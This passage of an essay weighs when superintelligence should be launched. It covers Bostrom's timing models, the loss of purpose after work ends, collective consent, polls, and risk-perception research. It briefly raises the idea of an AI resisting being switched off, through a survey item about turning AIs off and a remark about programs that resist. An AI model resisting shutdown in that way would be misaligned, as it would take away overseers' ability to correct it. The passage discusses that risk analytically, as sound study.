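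Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and said that everyone should try to prevent it. He thinks people need both an income and a sense of purpose, and that purpose matters more in the end. He believes policy can't supply purpose, but can slow job losses while society works out an answer. Anthropic adds that a firm that slows down alone would lose customers to its rivals, so any rules would have to apply to all firms. This position treats the end of work as something to delay, which is consistent, though strange for a company whose product may cause the problem.

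### What would still be worth doing

Bostrom's argument for an early launch assumes that life afterwards would be good. He had examined that assumption at length in *Deep Utopia*, his 2024 book about a world where technology has solved every practical problem.

He separates two ways in which people could become redundant. In the shallow way, machines do all the paid work, and people spend their time gardening, cooking, exercising and bringing up children. In the deep way, people could still do those things but would no longer have a practical reason to. A machine grows better tomatoes, a pill keeps people as fit as running would, and a robot may be a more patient parent.

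Bostrom thinks much of value would remain even then. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and could have richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that they could reach only by their own efforts, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also remain because of people's ties to each other and to their traditions. For example, if a daughter wants her father to come to her concert, a robot can't go in his place. If boredom were still a problem, technology might let people alter their minds so that they never felt bored.

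The father at the concert is the most convincing of these examples, because he doesn't have to pretend that anything depends on him. A goal adopted only to have a goal seems weaker, though many people have been happy devoting their lives to a hobby such as model railways. Changing one's brain to enjoy an empty life would remove the boredom without making the life less empty.

The philosopher John Danaher is more optimistic about games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argued that most paid work is bad for the people who do it and is getting worse, so they should welcome machines that take it over. He considered whether people should then merge with machines to stay useful, or stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other "virtual" pursuits. He preferred the second. His sense of "virtual" includes physical games such as football, whose goals matter only because the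 players have agreed that they do, as well as life in a headset.

Danaher drew on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Games let people become skilful, achieve something difficult and make friends, which are among the best things about good jobs. But Suits had doubts. At the end of his book *The Grasshopper*, the hero fears that most people wouldn't think life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

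Amodei gives a similar reason for optimism in a footnote. People still devote their lives to chess, Go and climbing mountains, and others admire them for it, although machines can do all of these better. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to DeepMind's AlphaGo, explaining that even the best human player would now be below something that nobody could beat. And climbing was never useful, so helicopters didn't remove the reason to do it, whereas a scientist who wants to cure cancer can't go on trying once a machine has cured it. Games can replace the satisfaction of doing something difficult but not that of being needed, which seems to have been what the refugees got from their job.

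Keynes would have said that people would be better off with less purpose. He made fun of the "purposive" man who doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, or really only the kittens' kittens. Such a man values what he does for its distant results and so never enjoys anything now. Keynes hoped that abundance would teach people to prefer "the good to the useful". If he was right, some of what Bostrom calls redundancy would be a relief.

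### The Pope on work and dignity

Catholic teaching has long held that work is more than a way to earn money. Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) rejects an "anti-human vision" that confuses a full life with "having more", and its chapter on work defends the dignity of workers and fair pay.

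Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas* criticizes this chapter for relying on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the dates of *Rerum Novarum* and of John Paul II's encyclical on work. The criticism has some force, because fair pay helps only people who have jobs. But John Paul II also held in the 1981 encyclical that the value of work comes mainly from the person who does it, not from what it produces, and that idea could still apply when machines do the work better. On that view, a carpenter whose chairs are worse than a robot's is still doing something worthwhile, though this leaves open who would pay for his wood.

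The teaching also implies that income alone wouldn't be enough, however generous. Anthropic's framework also states that "there is dignity in work", though it acknowledges that not everyone shares this judgement and that later generations may see it differently. Danaher would ask why, if work gives people dignity, so many would quit their jobs if they won the lottery.

### Asking AI what life is for

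Some people hope superintelligence will help solve the problem it creates. Musk and Hassabis want AI to help explain the universe. Anthropic expects that a society where most income no longer comes from work would need AI's help to decide how to respond.

AI could help with the factual part of the question. People are often bad at predicting what will make them happy, and a system with detailed information about someone might detect that she is at her best when teaching. It might also find moral arguments that nobody has thought of. But people who disagree about the good life have no test comparable to a mathematician's line-by-line check of a machine's proof. If an AI concluded that a life of games was as good as a life of service, they couldn't easily tell whether this was a discovery or an opinion it had picked up from its training. The company that trained it might also prefer some answers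 to others.

Even a correct answer might not give anyone a purpose. A man who learns from a perfectly reliable adviser that he ought to breed orchids still has to come to care about them. And if working out how to live is one of the worthwhile things left to do, people may not want a machine to finish it for them.

Exploring the question of purpose does not require building superintelligence quickly. Existing models can already discuss philosophy, and people will still be able to ask the question in twenty years. A society that hurried in the hope of an answer would also have to decide what to do about jobs and income before it had any reason to trust that answer.

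### Whether drudgery is a reason to hurry

Each year of delay is another year in which people clean offices at night or pick fruit in the heat. Someone in a miserable job may reasonably resent it when philosophers who enjoy their own work say that work gives life meaning. But losing a year of leisure is much less bad than dying.

Suppose a woman of 25 expects to work until 65 and die at 85, and that a year with a job is worth four fifths of a year without one. Ending work now would give her the equivalent of eight extra years, so she should accept a risk of death of up to about 13 percent if the alternative were to work until retirement. If she can wait for the risk to fall, each year of delay loses her the equivalent of a fifth of a year without a job, out of about 60, so a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. In Bostrom's example of a 50 percent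 risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points. Even if a year with a job were only half as good as one without, a fall of less than one point would be enough.

The young have the most to gain from an end to work because they have the most working years ahead of them, while a 64-year-old has almost nothing to gain. Cures matter most to the old, who need them soonest. A developer who appeals to both hopes is therefore combining benefits that matter most to different people.

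Ordinary progress can also shorten the working week. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year and people take all of the gain as free time, a 40-hour week could fall to 32 hours in about 11 years and to Keynes's 15 in about 50, with no loss of income. But their incomes would also stop growing, and so far people have mostly chosen higher incomes over shorter hours. If they do so when they have a choice, that is some evidence that freedom from work isn't urgent for them.

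Poverty is a stronger reason to hurry, because it kills people as well as making them miserable. Roughly 800 million people live on less than three dollars a day. If superintelligence made them rich, each year of delay would do them great harm. But anyone who wants to end poverty soon could start without superintelligence, because the world can already afford to help. If these people fall short of three dollars by an average of one dollar a day, closing the gap would take less than 300 billion dollars a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of world output, plus the cost of getting the money to them. Rich countries haven't done this, so they might not share the much larger fortune that superintelligence could bring.

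A loss of purpose would reduce the benefits of success, and income gains justify only a limited risk even without that loss. In the small example based on Jones's model, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, so a loss of purpose that made each year a seventh worse would cancel the gain. Nobody knows whether the loss would be that large, and people who hate their jobs might not lose any purpose at all.

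People would probably adapt better if they had more time. Schools could prepare children for lives that don't revolve around a career, and towns could experiment with shorter weeks before anyone's job disappeared. Keynes thought the change would take a hundred years and still expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", while Musk forecasts that it will take 10 to 20 years.

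## Whose lives are at stake and who gets to decide

A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation risks his own life, but a company that launches superintelligence so that he can live longer also risks the lives of his neighbours, children too young to understand the choice, and everyone who would rather wait. Even if Bostrom's models are right about which gambles would lengthen the average life, somebody would still need the authority to take one on behalf of eight billion people.

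### Asking everyone's permission

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagined a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills them all. Any sane family would say no, but the driver gave them the choice. Häggström wrote that Sam Altman has asked very few or perhaps none of the people whose lives his products may put at risk.

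Five minutes is a tiny benefit compared with a cure for ageing, so we can't use the story to judge how much risk superintelligence would justify. It better illustrates the need for permission, because a driver who offered the family a million pounds for the jump would still have to ask them first.

Häggström also warned against approving risks one release at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". If companies took a 2 percent risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

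In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse. Häggström accepted in 2025 that this can't work for projects that affect everyone, because giving each person a veto would in effect forbid all such projects. He asked instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections focused mainly on AI risk and voters who understood it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström set the minimum at consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and thought the omission suggested "a shockingly elitist mindset". Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people".

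A reader raised a similar complaint with Bostrom, objecting that in the surgery analogy a planner decides when to operate, whatever the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can work out how a choice would affect people without settling who ought to make it. Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does leave aside who should decide, but where the paper touches on that question, Bostrom treats public opinion largely as a hazard. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass political movement against AI than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. He may be right, but anyone who takes consent seriously has to accept that the public might decide to wait longer than is optimal in the paper's models.

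A worldwide majority would be hard to get. About 2.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 18. If they count as part of the population but can't vote, a majority would require the votes of 71 percent of all adults. A majority vote also wouldn't protect the people who were outvoted. If 60 percent agreed, more than three billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted.

Waiting also affects people who never agreed to it. A woman of 85 who would gladly take the gamble will probably die during a long delay, and those who voted for the delay will have decided that for her. But her claim is weaker than it looks, because a dying patient may be entitled to try a drug that could kill him, but not one that could kill everyone else on the ward. People who make her wait are refusing to be put in danger for her benefit, while people who launch would endanger others against their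 will. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will see no difference between the two, but then they can't give special weight to anyone's consent, including hers.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that imposing a risk on others can't always be wrong, because people do it all the time, for example by driving to work. But a ten-mile drive in America has about a one in eight million chance of killing somebody, while a 1 percent extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Drivers must also obey speed limits and licensing rules set by governments that voters can remove, which is roughly the kind of collective consent Häggström wants.

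### What polls have found

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, published a Statement on Superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would turn something like Häggström's demand into policy. Five Nobel laureates signed the statement.

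The institute published a poll with the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence, and read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". The table gives some results from the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

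| View of superhuman AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Developers should build it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Developers should build it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to build it | 66% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to build it | 58% |
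| The possible extinction of humanity is a good reason not to build it | 66% |

At least 24 percent of respondents must have considered ending death a good reason to build superhuman AI and extinction a good reason not to. These people evidently don't think that a good goal settles whether to pursue it.

The pollsters also asked about "expert-level AI", their term for AGI, and 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to build it. The drop to 58 percent may partly reflect unease about ending ageing and death, and partly unease about the more powerful AI.

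Respondents who knew more about what AI can already do were more worried. Of the roughly one quarter who scored best on a quiz about this, 79 percent called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who scored lowest. In both groups, 55 percent called ending death a good reason to build it. The better-informed electorate Häggström wants might well be more cautious, though people who learn about AI may also differ from others in other ways.

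The institute's leaders have somewhat overstated what the poll shows. Fortune (2025) quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible, but the other 95 percent include people who chose normal business processes and people who weren't sure. The Future of Life Institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, but it polled only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity.

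Polls by other organisations point the same way but less strongly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37 percent of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. In a Quinnipiac poll that April, 44 percent thought AI would do more harm than good and 38 percent thought the opposite. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI in general, much as in 2022. These questions weren't about superintelligence, and people may mind ordinary AI less. But the long descriptions in the institute's poll may also have prompted some of the opposition it found.

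The institute's pollsters didn't ask how much extinction risk people would accept in return for a cure for ageing, a number that Bostrom's and Jones's models need. Even the 34 percent who wanted confirmation of safety may disagree about whether a 1 percent risk counts as safe. Häggström guesses that if the average person were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. That seems quite likely, but a survey could test it by giving people in several countries a specific gamble and varying the odds.

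### The old and the young

Bostrom acknowledges that no launch date suits everyone. If people care only about their own survival, the old and the sick should want an early launch because they may not live to see a late one, while the young can wait until a launch is safer.

The table shows how far apart they are by applying Bostrom's timing rule to people of different ages. It replaces his constant death rate with one that is 1 percent a year at age 62 and doubles every eight years. The risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch gives survivors of any age another 1,400 years on average.

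| Age today | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of dying during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 years | 2% | 3% |
| 40 | 19 years | 6% | 7% |
| 60 | 11 years | 16% | 14% |
| 85 | 1.3 years | 44% | 10% |

The 20-year-old has a 94 percent chance of reaching the long life if she chooses the date, and a 56 percent chance if the 85-year-old does. The 85-year-old would almost certainly be dead by the date the 20-year-old would choose. The world's median adult is in their early forties, so if everyone voted purely for their own survival, the middle voter would want to wait about 18 years.

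In fact, people's opinions don't seem to follow these interests. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the 64 percent who opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions were older than average, and the 16 percent who were happy for companies to go ahead were younger. Bostrom had warned that opinions needn't follow interests. Older people may think AI is more dangerous than younger people do, expect less from it, or care about their grandchildren. They may also not have worked out how much they personally stand to gain or lose.

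Bostrom also worries that the people who control the launch will usually be neither very old nor very ill. They could gain by waiting for decades, and then successors of the same age might delay it again. He thinks competition makes endless delay unlikely unless a single company or an international body is in charge. At the moment the danger seems to be launching too soon, since the leaders of the four main companies are in a hurry even though they are middle-aged.

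### The rich and the poor

If poor people get a share of the benefits, they should want a launch a little sooner than rich people do. Suppose life after launch would be twice as good as now for a comfortable person and four times as good for a poor one. With a 3 percent discount rate and the same starting risk, Bostrom's model gives a best wait of 6.7 years for the comfortable person and about 5 years for the poor one. Poverty changes the best date much less than age does.

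Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait, although poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap.

Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, should favour an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the poor are all worse off in some way, and all gain from an earlier launch. But the argument depends on counting the old as worse off, and someone could say they are better off because they have already had more life.

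Bostrom argues against that reply by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just because he has lived fewer years so far, since both will die at 30 without treatment. Bostrom thinks the total length of a life is a better measure. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and people of 100 have already lived longer than most children will.

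Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence. But a five-year-old who dies in a failed launch will have lived far fewer years than anyone who dies of old age while waiting. A prioritarian who looks at how lives turn out, rather than at what people could expect beforehand, should give that child's loss more weight than almost any other. Bostrom's argument leaves out this reason for caution, which may well outweigh the extra concern for the old.

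### People who care about each other

The models also treat people as if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replies that although a grandmother might accept a later launch for her granddaughter's sake, the granddaughter might also accept an earlier one for her grandmother's. He thinks these family concerns come to "roughly a wash".

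The table's assumptions support him. If the 85-year-old and the 20-year-old are grandmother and granddaughter, and each cares as much about the other's survival as her own, both should want to wait about five years. That is less than four years longer than the grandmother would wait if she considered only herself, and 24 years less than the granddaughter would. Caring about family can therefore make people more willing to hurry.

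The wish that the world shouldn't end is different, because no opposite wish cancels it out. Häggström objects that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom discusses only people alive today. Bostrom granted that such preferences would need a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction. He had planned to include one in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but left it for future work, which he wrote in a note introducing the paper "might never get done".

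### Counting people who don't exist yet

Even if everyone alive agreed to the gamble, it would still put at stake the lives of people who can't vote because they haven't been born. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many such people there could be.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, $10^{23}$ people could live there at once. If each life lasts about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars means more than ten trillion people never live. If people could live as computer simulations, each second of delay would mean about $10^{29}$ people never live.

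Bostrom concluded that this argument favors caution over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, a 1 percent chance of losing it is as bad as a certain delay of ten million years. Waiting ten years would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million.

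In practice the best wait would be shorter than this suggests, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that danger against the danger of the launch. Let $s$ be the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity, and suppose that a successful launch would remove it. With $P$ as the risk at launch and $r$ as the rate at which safety work lowers it, waiting is worthwhile until

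$$rP=s(1-P), \quad\text{so}\quad P^*=\frac{s}{s+r}.$$

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula for people alive today, with humanity's yearly risk of death in place of an individual's. Humanity's risk is presumably much lower, so humanity can wait longer. The table again uses a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year.

| Who counts | Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
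|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now (basic model) | Not included | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 1% | 17 years | 9% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone who might ever live | None, for a billion years | 169 years | About 1 in 100 million |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept even higher risks. Someone who counts future people therefore doesn't have to insist on perfect safety, unless they think the world is already very safe.

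The case for caution may also depend less on the distant future than *Astronomical Waste* implies. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog assumes that humanity faces the same extinction risk every century. If that risk is 10 percent, people who survive this century can expect a future of about ten centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of having that future by ten percentage points, which is worth one century. If the risk is 1 percent, the future is ten times as long but the gain in probability is a tenth as large, so the value is still one century. The value becomes astronomical only if the risk later falls and stays low. Bostrom would say that a safe superintelligence could bring that about, but nobody knows whether it would.

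Even if people live only a hundred years, eight billion of them have 800 billion years of life between them. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated that if everybody died tomorrow, the people then alive would lose 247 billion years of life. He argued that fairly small reductions in that risk could be highly cost-effective even for someone who counted only those people.

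Häggström now considers arguments about distant generations an "impractical detour". A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average if only living people count, and 10 billion if there could be $10^{16}$ people in the future. He sees no need for the second number when AI might kill us and our families by 2030.

### The case for people already alive

Some people defend Bostrom's choice to count only the living. One reader argued that if $10^{23}$ possible people matter as much as we do, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison, and that a moral theory with this result isn't worth taking seriously. A daughter whose father has Alzheimer's can reasonably feel that she has a duty to him that she doesn't have to somebody in another galaxy a million years from now.

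Bostrom added that governments already act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everybody who might ever live, since they spend far more on services for the living than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. A critic answered that governments do plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. The critic also thought any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

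The infertility example usefully separates caring less about future people from not caring whether there are any. In experiments by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, most participants didn't judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the plainest form. More did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. Most people probably hold a view between the two extremes.

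Such a view can change the answer considerably, even for someone who still cares about the living and doesn't care about other galaxies. Suppose this person values humanity's having a future as much as all the extra years that a launch today could give the living. In the basic example, the best wait would then rise from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 8 percent.

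People who count only the living and people who count everyone can still agree on several policies. In the basic example, both should want to wait at least 9.4 years, because until then waiting improves the chances of the living too. Both should want to spend heavily on safety research and on medicines that would keep old people alive during the wait. Neither has a reason to support a permanent ban if superintelligence could become safe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted anything that permanently and drastically limited humanity's potential as a disaster comparable to extinction.

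People who count only the living and people who count future generations disagree most when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, someone who counts only the living should launch immediately under the basic model. If other dangers also carry a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year, someone who counts future generations should wait about 170 years. Unless ordinary medicine improved greatly, everyone who could have voted on the delay would be dead by then.

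## How hope for a benefit changes estimates of risk

Someone who longs for a cure may support a dangerous launch of superintelligence because she decides that the cure is worth the risk, which can be reasonable. She may instead persuade herself that the risk is small. That is a mistake, because how much she wants the cure has no effect on how likely the superintelligence is to kill her.

Suppose two brothers have the same faulty heart valve, and a surgeon tells them that 5 percent of patients die during the operation to replace it. One is a mountain guide who can't work until it's fixed, so he chooses the operation. The other is a retired accountant who only gets breathless on the stairs, so he doesn't. They agree about the risk, and neither has made a mistake. But before the operation, the guide starts telling his friends that the risk is more like 1 percent. He may be right if a new scan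 has shown that his heart is unusually strong, but he is fooling himself if he lowered his estimate only because he wants to be back on the mountain.

Bostrom's and Jones's models already account for the size of the benefit, so if hope for that benefit also lowers the estimate of risk, the benefit is counted twice. In Bostrom's basic example, if hope made a starting risk of 50 percent look like 40 percent, the wait before launch would shorten from 9.4 years to 7.3. People would then launch believing the risk was 19 percent when it was really 23 percent.

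A person can also have good reasons for combining high hopes for advanced AI with a low estimate of its risk. Someone who thinks it will be easy to understand and steer should expect more cures and fewer disasters, while someone who mainly thinks it will be extremely powerful should expect more cures and more disasters.

### Liking something makes it seem safer

People tend to think that risky things are useless and useful things are safe. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured this tendency in two ways and found it robust. The tendency depended on people's overall opinion of an activity. Those who liked it rated its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the opposite.

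The pattern is odd because societies usually ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain tend to be useful. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people may judge both risk and benefit by "affect", a quick feeling that something is good or bad. Someone asked how risky nuclear power is may consult that feeling instead of thinking about accident records, and may consult it again when asked how useful nuclear power is. The paper calls this shortcut the affect heuristic.

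Researchers tested whether the link between perceived risk and benefit comes from careful thought by hurrying people. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and roller blades. Some had unlimited time, while others had about five seconds for each answer. If the link came from careful thought, hurrying should have weakened it, but the link was stronger under time pressure. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that one rating always falls as the other rises.) The groups were small, though, and when the researchers calculated the correlations for each student separately, the averages were −0.33 and −0.45, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

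Their other experiment is closer to what happens when an AI company talks about cures. In it, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Depending on their group, they read only that the technologies were very useful, only that they weren't, only that they were dangerous, or only that they were safe. The passage on the benefits of nuclear power covered its independence from imported oil and its almost unlimited supply, and didn't mention safety. Yet the students who read only that the technologies were very useful then rated all three as less risky, on average.

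Many people didn't follow the pattern. A passage changed the intended rating only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They published their analysis plan beforehand. The table shows the average changes on a ten-point scale.

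| What people read | Rating the passage didn't mention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Again, hearing that a technology was very useful made it seem safer, but hearing that it was of little use didn't make it seem more dangerous. News about risk also changed people's view of the benefits more than news about benefits changed their view of the risk. Frightening people about AI might therefore make them too sceptical that it could cure diseases, just as exciting them about cures might make them too relaxed about its dangers.

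Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. Readers might instead reason that governments wouldn't rely so heavily on a technology unless it were fairly safe. The pattern also isn't universal. In *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, 159 people rated 15 health-related items, and risk rose with benefit for some items but fell for others. Nobody knows how a change of 0.62 on a ten-point scale would translate into the estimated probability of human extinction.

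### Wishful thinking and reminders of death

Wishful thinking means believing something because one wants it to be true. The economist Guy Mayraz tested for it by randomly assigning participants to be farmers, who would earn more if the price of wheat was high, or bakers, who would earn more if it was low. Everyone saw the same kind of price charts and could earn a bonus for an accurate forecast. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, and a bigger bonus for accuracy didn't reduce the difference. Because the roles were random, the stake must have caused the difference. A few pounds were enough to bias these students' forecasts, so shares in an AI company might bias their owners' estimates of risk too.

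Jan Engelmann and his colleagues asked more than 1,700 people to identify patterns, some of which meant that they might get an electric shock or lose money. People were worse at recognising the patterns that meant bad news, especially when the patterns were hard to make out, but the effect disappeared when the patterns were about winning money. This suggests that people may be more inclined to deny what they fear than to exaggerate what they hope for. If so, an AI researcher who cares little about cures could still underestimate the risk of catastrophe because it is frightening. The risk from a machine that nobody has built is also very hard to make out, which could make the effect stronger.

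Wishful thinking doesn't appear in every experiment. When the psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the older studies, they found a clear effect on yes-or-no guesses about chance events, such as whether the next card would win, but little effect on numerical probabilities. Hope might even make people less optimistic about some risks. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* hypothesizes that hopeful people are more optimistic about the risk of clear-cut events but less optimistic about the risk of ambiguous ones.

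Fear of death could make life extension more attractive. Experiments on the effects of thinking about death typically ask half the participants to write about their own death and the other half to write about something else unpleasant, such as toothache. Uri Lifshin and his colleagues reported that thinking about death made people who weren't very religious more supportive of extending life indefinitely. In surveys by Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues, people who were more anxious about death were also more willing to accept uploading minds to computers. But researchers have had trouble replicating results in this field. In one of its best-known experiments, thinking about death made Americans more defensive of their country, but many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment and didn't find the effect.

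Even if the results on life extension are right, they don't show that anyone misjudged a risk. A person who has just thought about dying may simply value a longer life more, as the mountain guide valued his operation. To find out whether reminders of death distort judgements about AI, researchers would have to ask people how likely AI is to kill everyone and see whether the reminders lowered their estimates.

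### Surveys of AI experts and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic experts on AI in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI improving people's health or treating humans as a threat. Members of the public who thought AI more beneficial also thought it less risky, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. Differences in perceived benefit could account for about 41 percent of the variation in perceived risk among the public but only 9 percent among the experts.

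This fits the idea that people who know less about a subject rely more on their feelings. But some of the link must come from the developments themselves, since an AI that treats humans as a threat is both more dangerous and less useful than one that improves their health. Each person saw a random selection of developments, so someone who got several bad ones would have given higher risk and lower benefit ratings without any bias. The link also has exceptions. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion study, the German public thought AI that makes valuable art was fairly safe but useless.

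The experts rated the risks lower than the public did, and they also gave risk less weight when judging whether a development would be good overall. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Experts who saw more benefit in these developments also thought them more likely to happen within ten years, but this link was much weaker among the public. The link among experts could reflect wishful thinking, or people might choose to work on technologies they already expect to succeed.

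In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, 41 percent saw both large benefits and large risks in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe that survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and also ran a larger one. In June and July 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. Eighty-seven percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public in 2023, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

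When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried people most about AI, only 3 percent named a threat to human existence. More named malicious use, misinformation or the loss of jobs. These answers don't show how likely the other 97 percent think extinction is, because somebody who puts it at 5 percent may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5 percent was the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Both surveys are old for this field, and opinions may have changed as AI has improved.

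About half of the researchers in the 2024 survey thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than the doubters to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name extinction or the control of AI as their main worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent). Believing that AGI is coming seems to strengthen both hopes and fears, which is not what we would expect if enthusiasm simply drove out fear.

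Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found evidence that points the other way. Of the 1,090 people he emailed, 111 replied, about two thirds of them academics. He asked them when developers should build AGI and how much they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. People who saw AI as a tool they could control also tended to think that others overstated the risk of catastrophe.

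This correlation could arise because wanting AGI makes people think it is safe. The influence could also run the other way, since anyone who believes in a working off switch has less reason to wait. Or both opinions could come from a person's job, because an engineer who switches programs off every day may find it hard to imagine one that resists. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about research on AI safety, but their lack of worry could be either a result of not having read it or the reason they hadn't.

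His survey also suggests that people don't divide neatly into the two camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

### Who joins the companies and who warns about them

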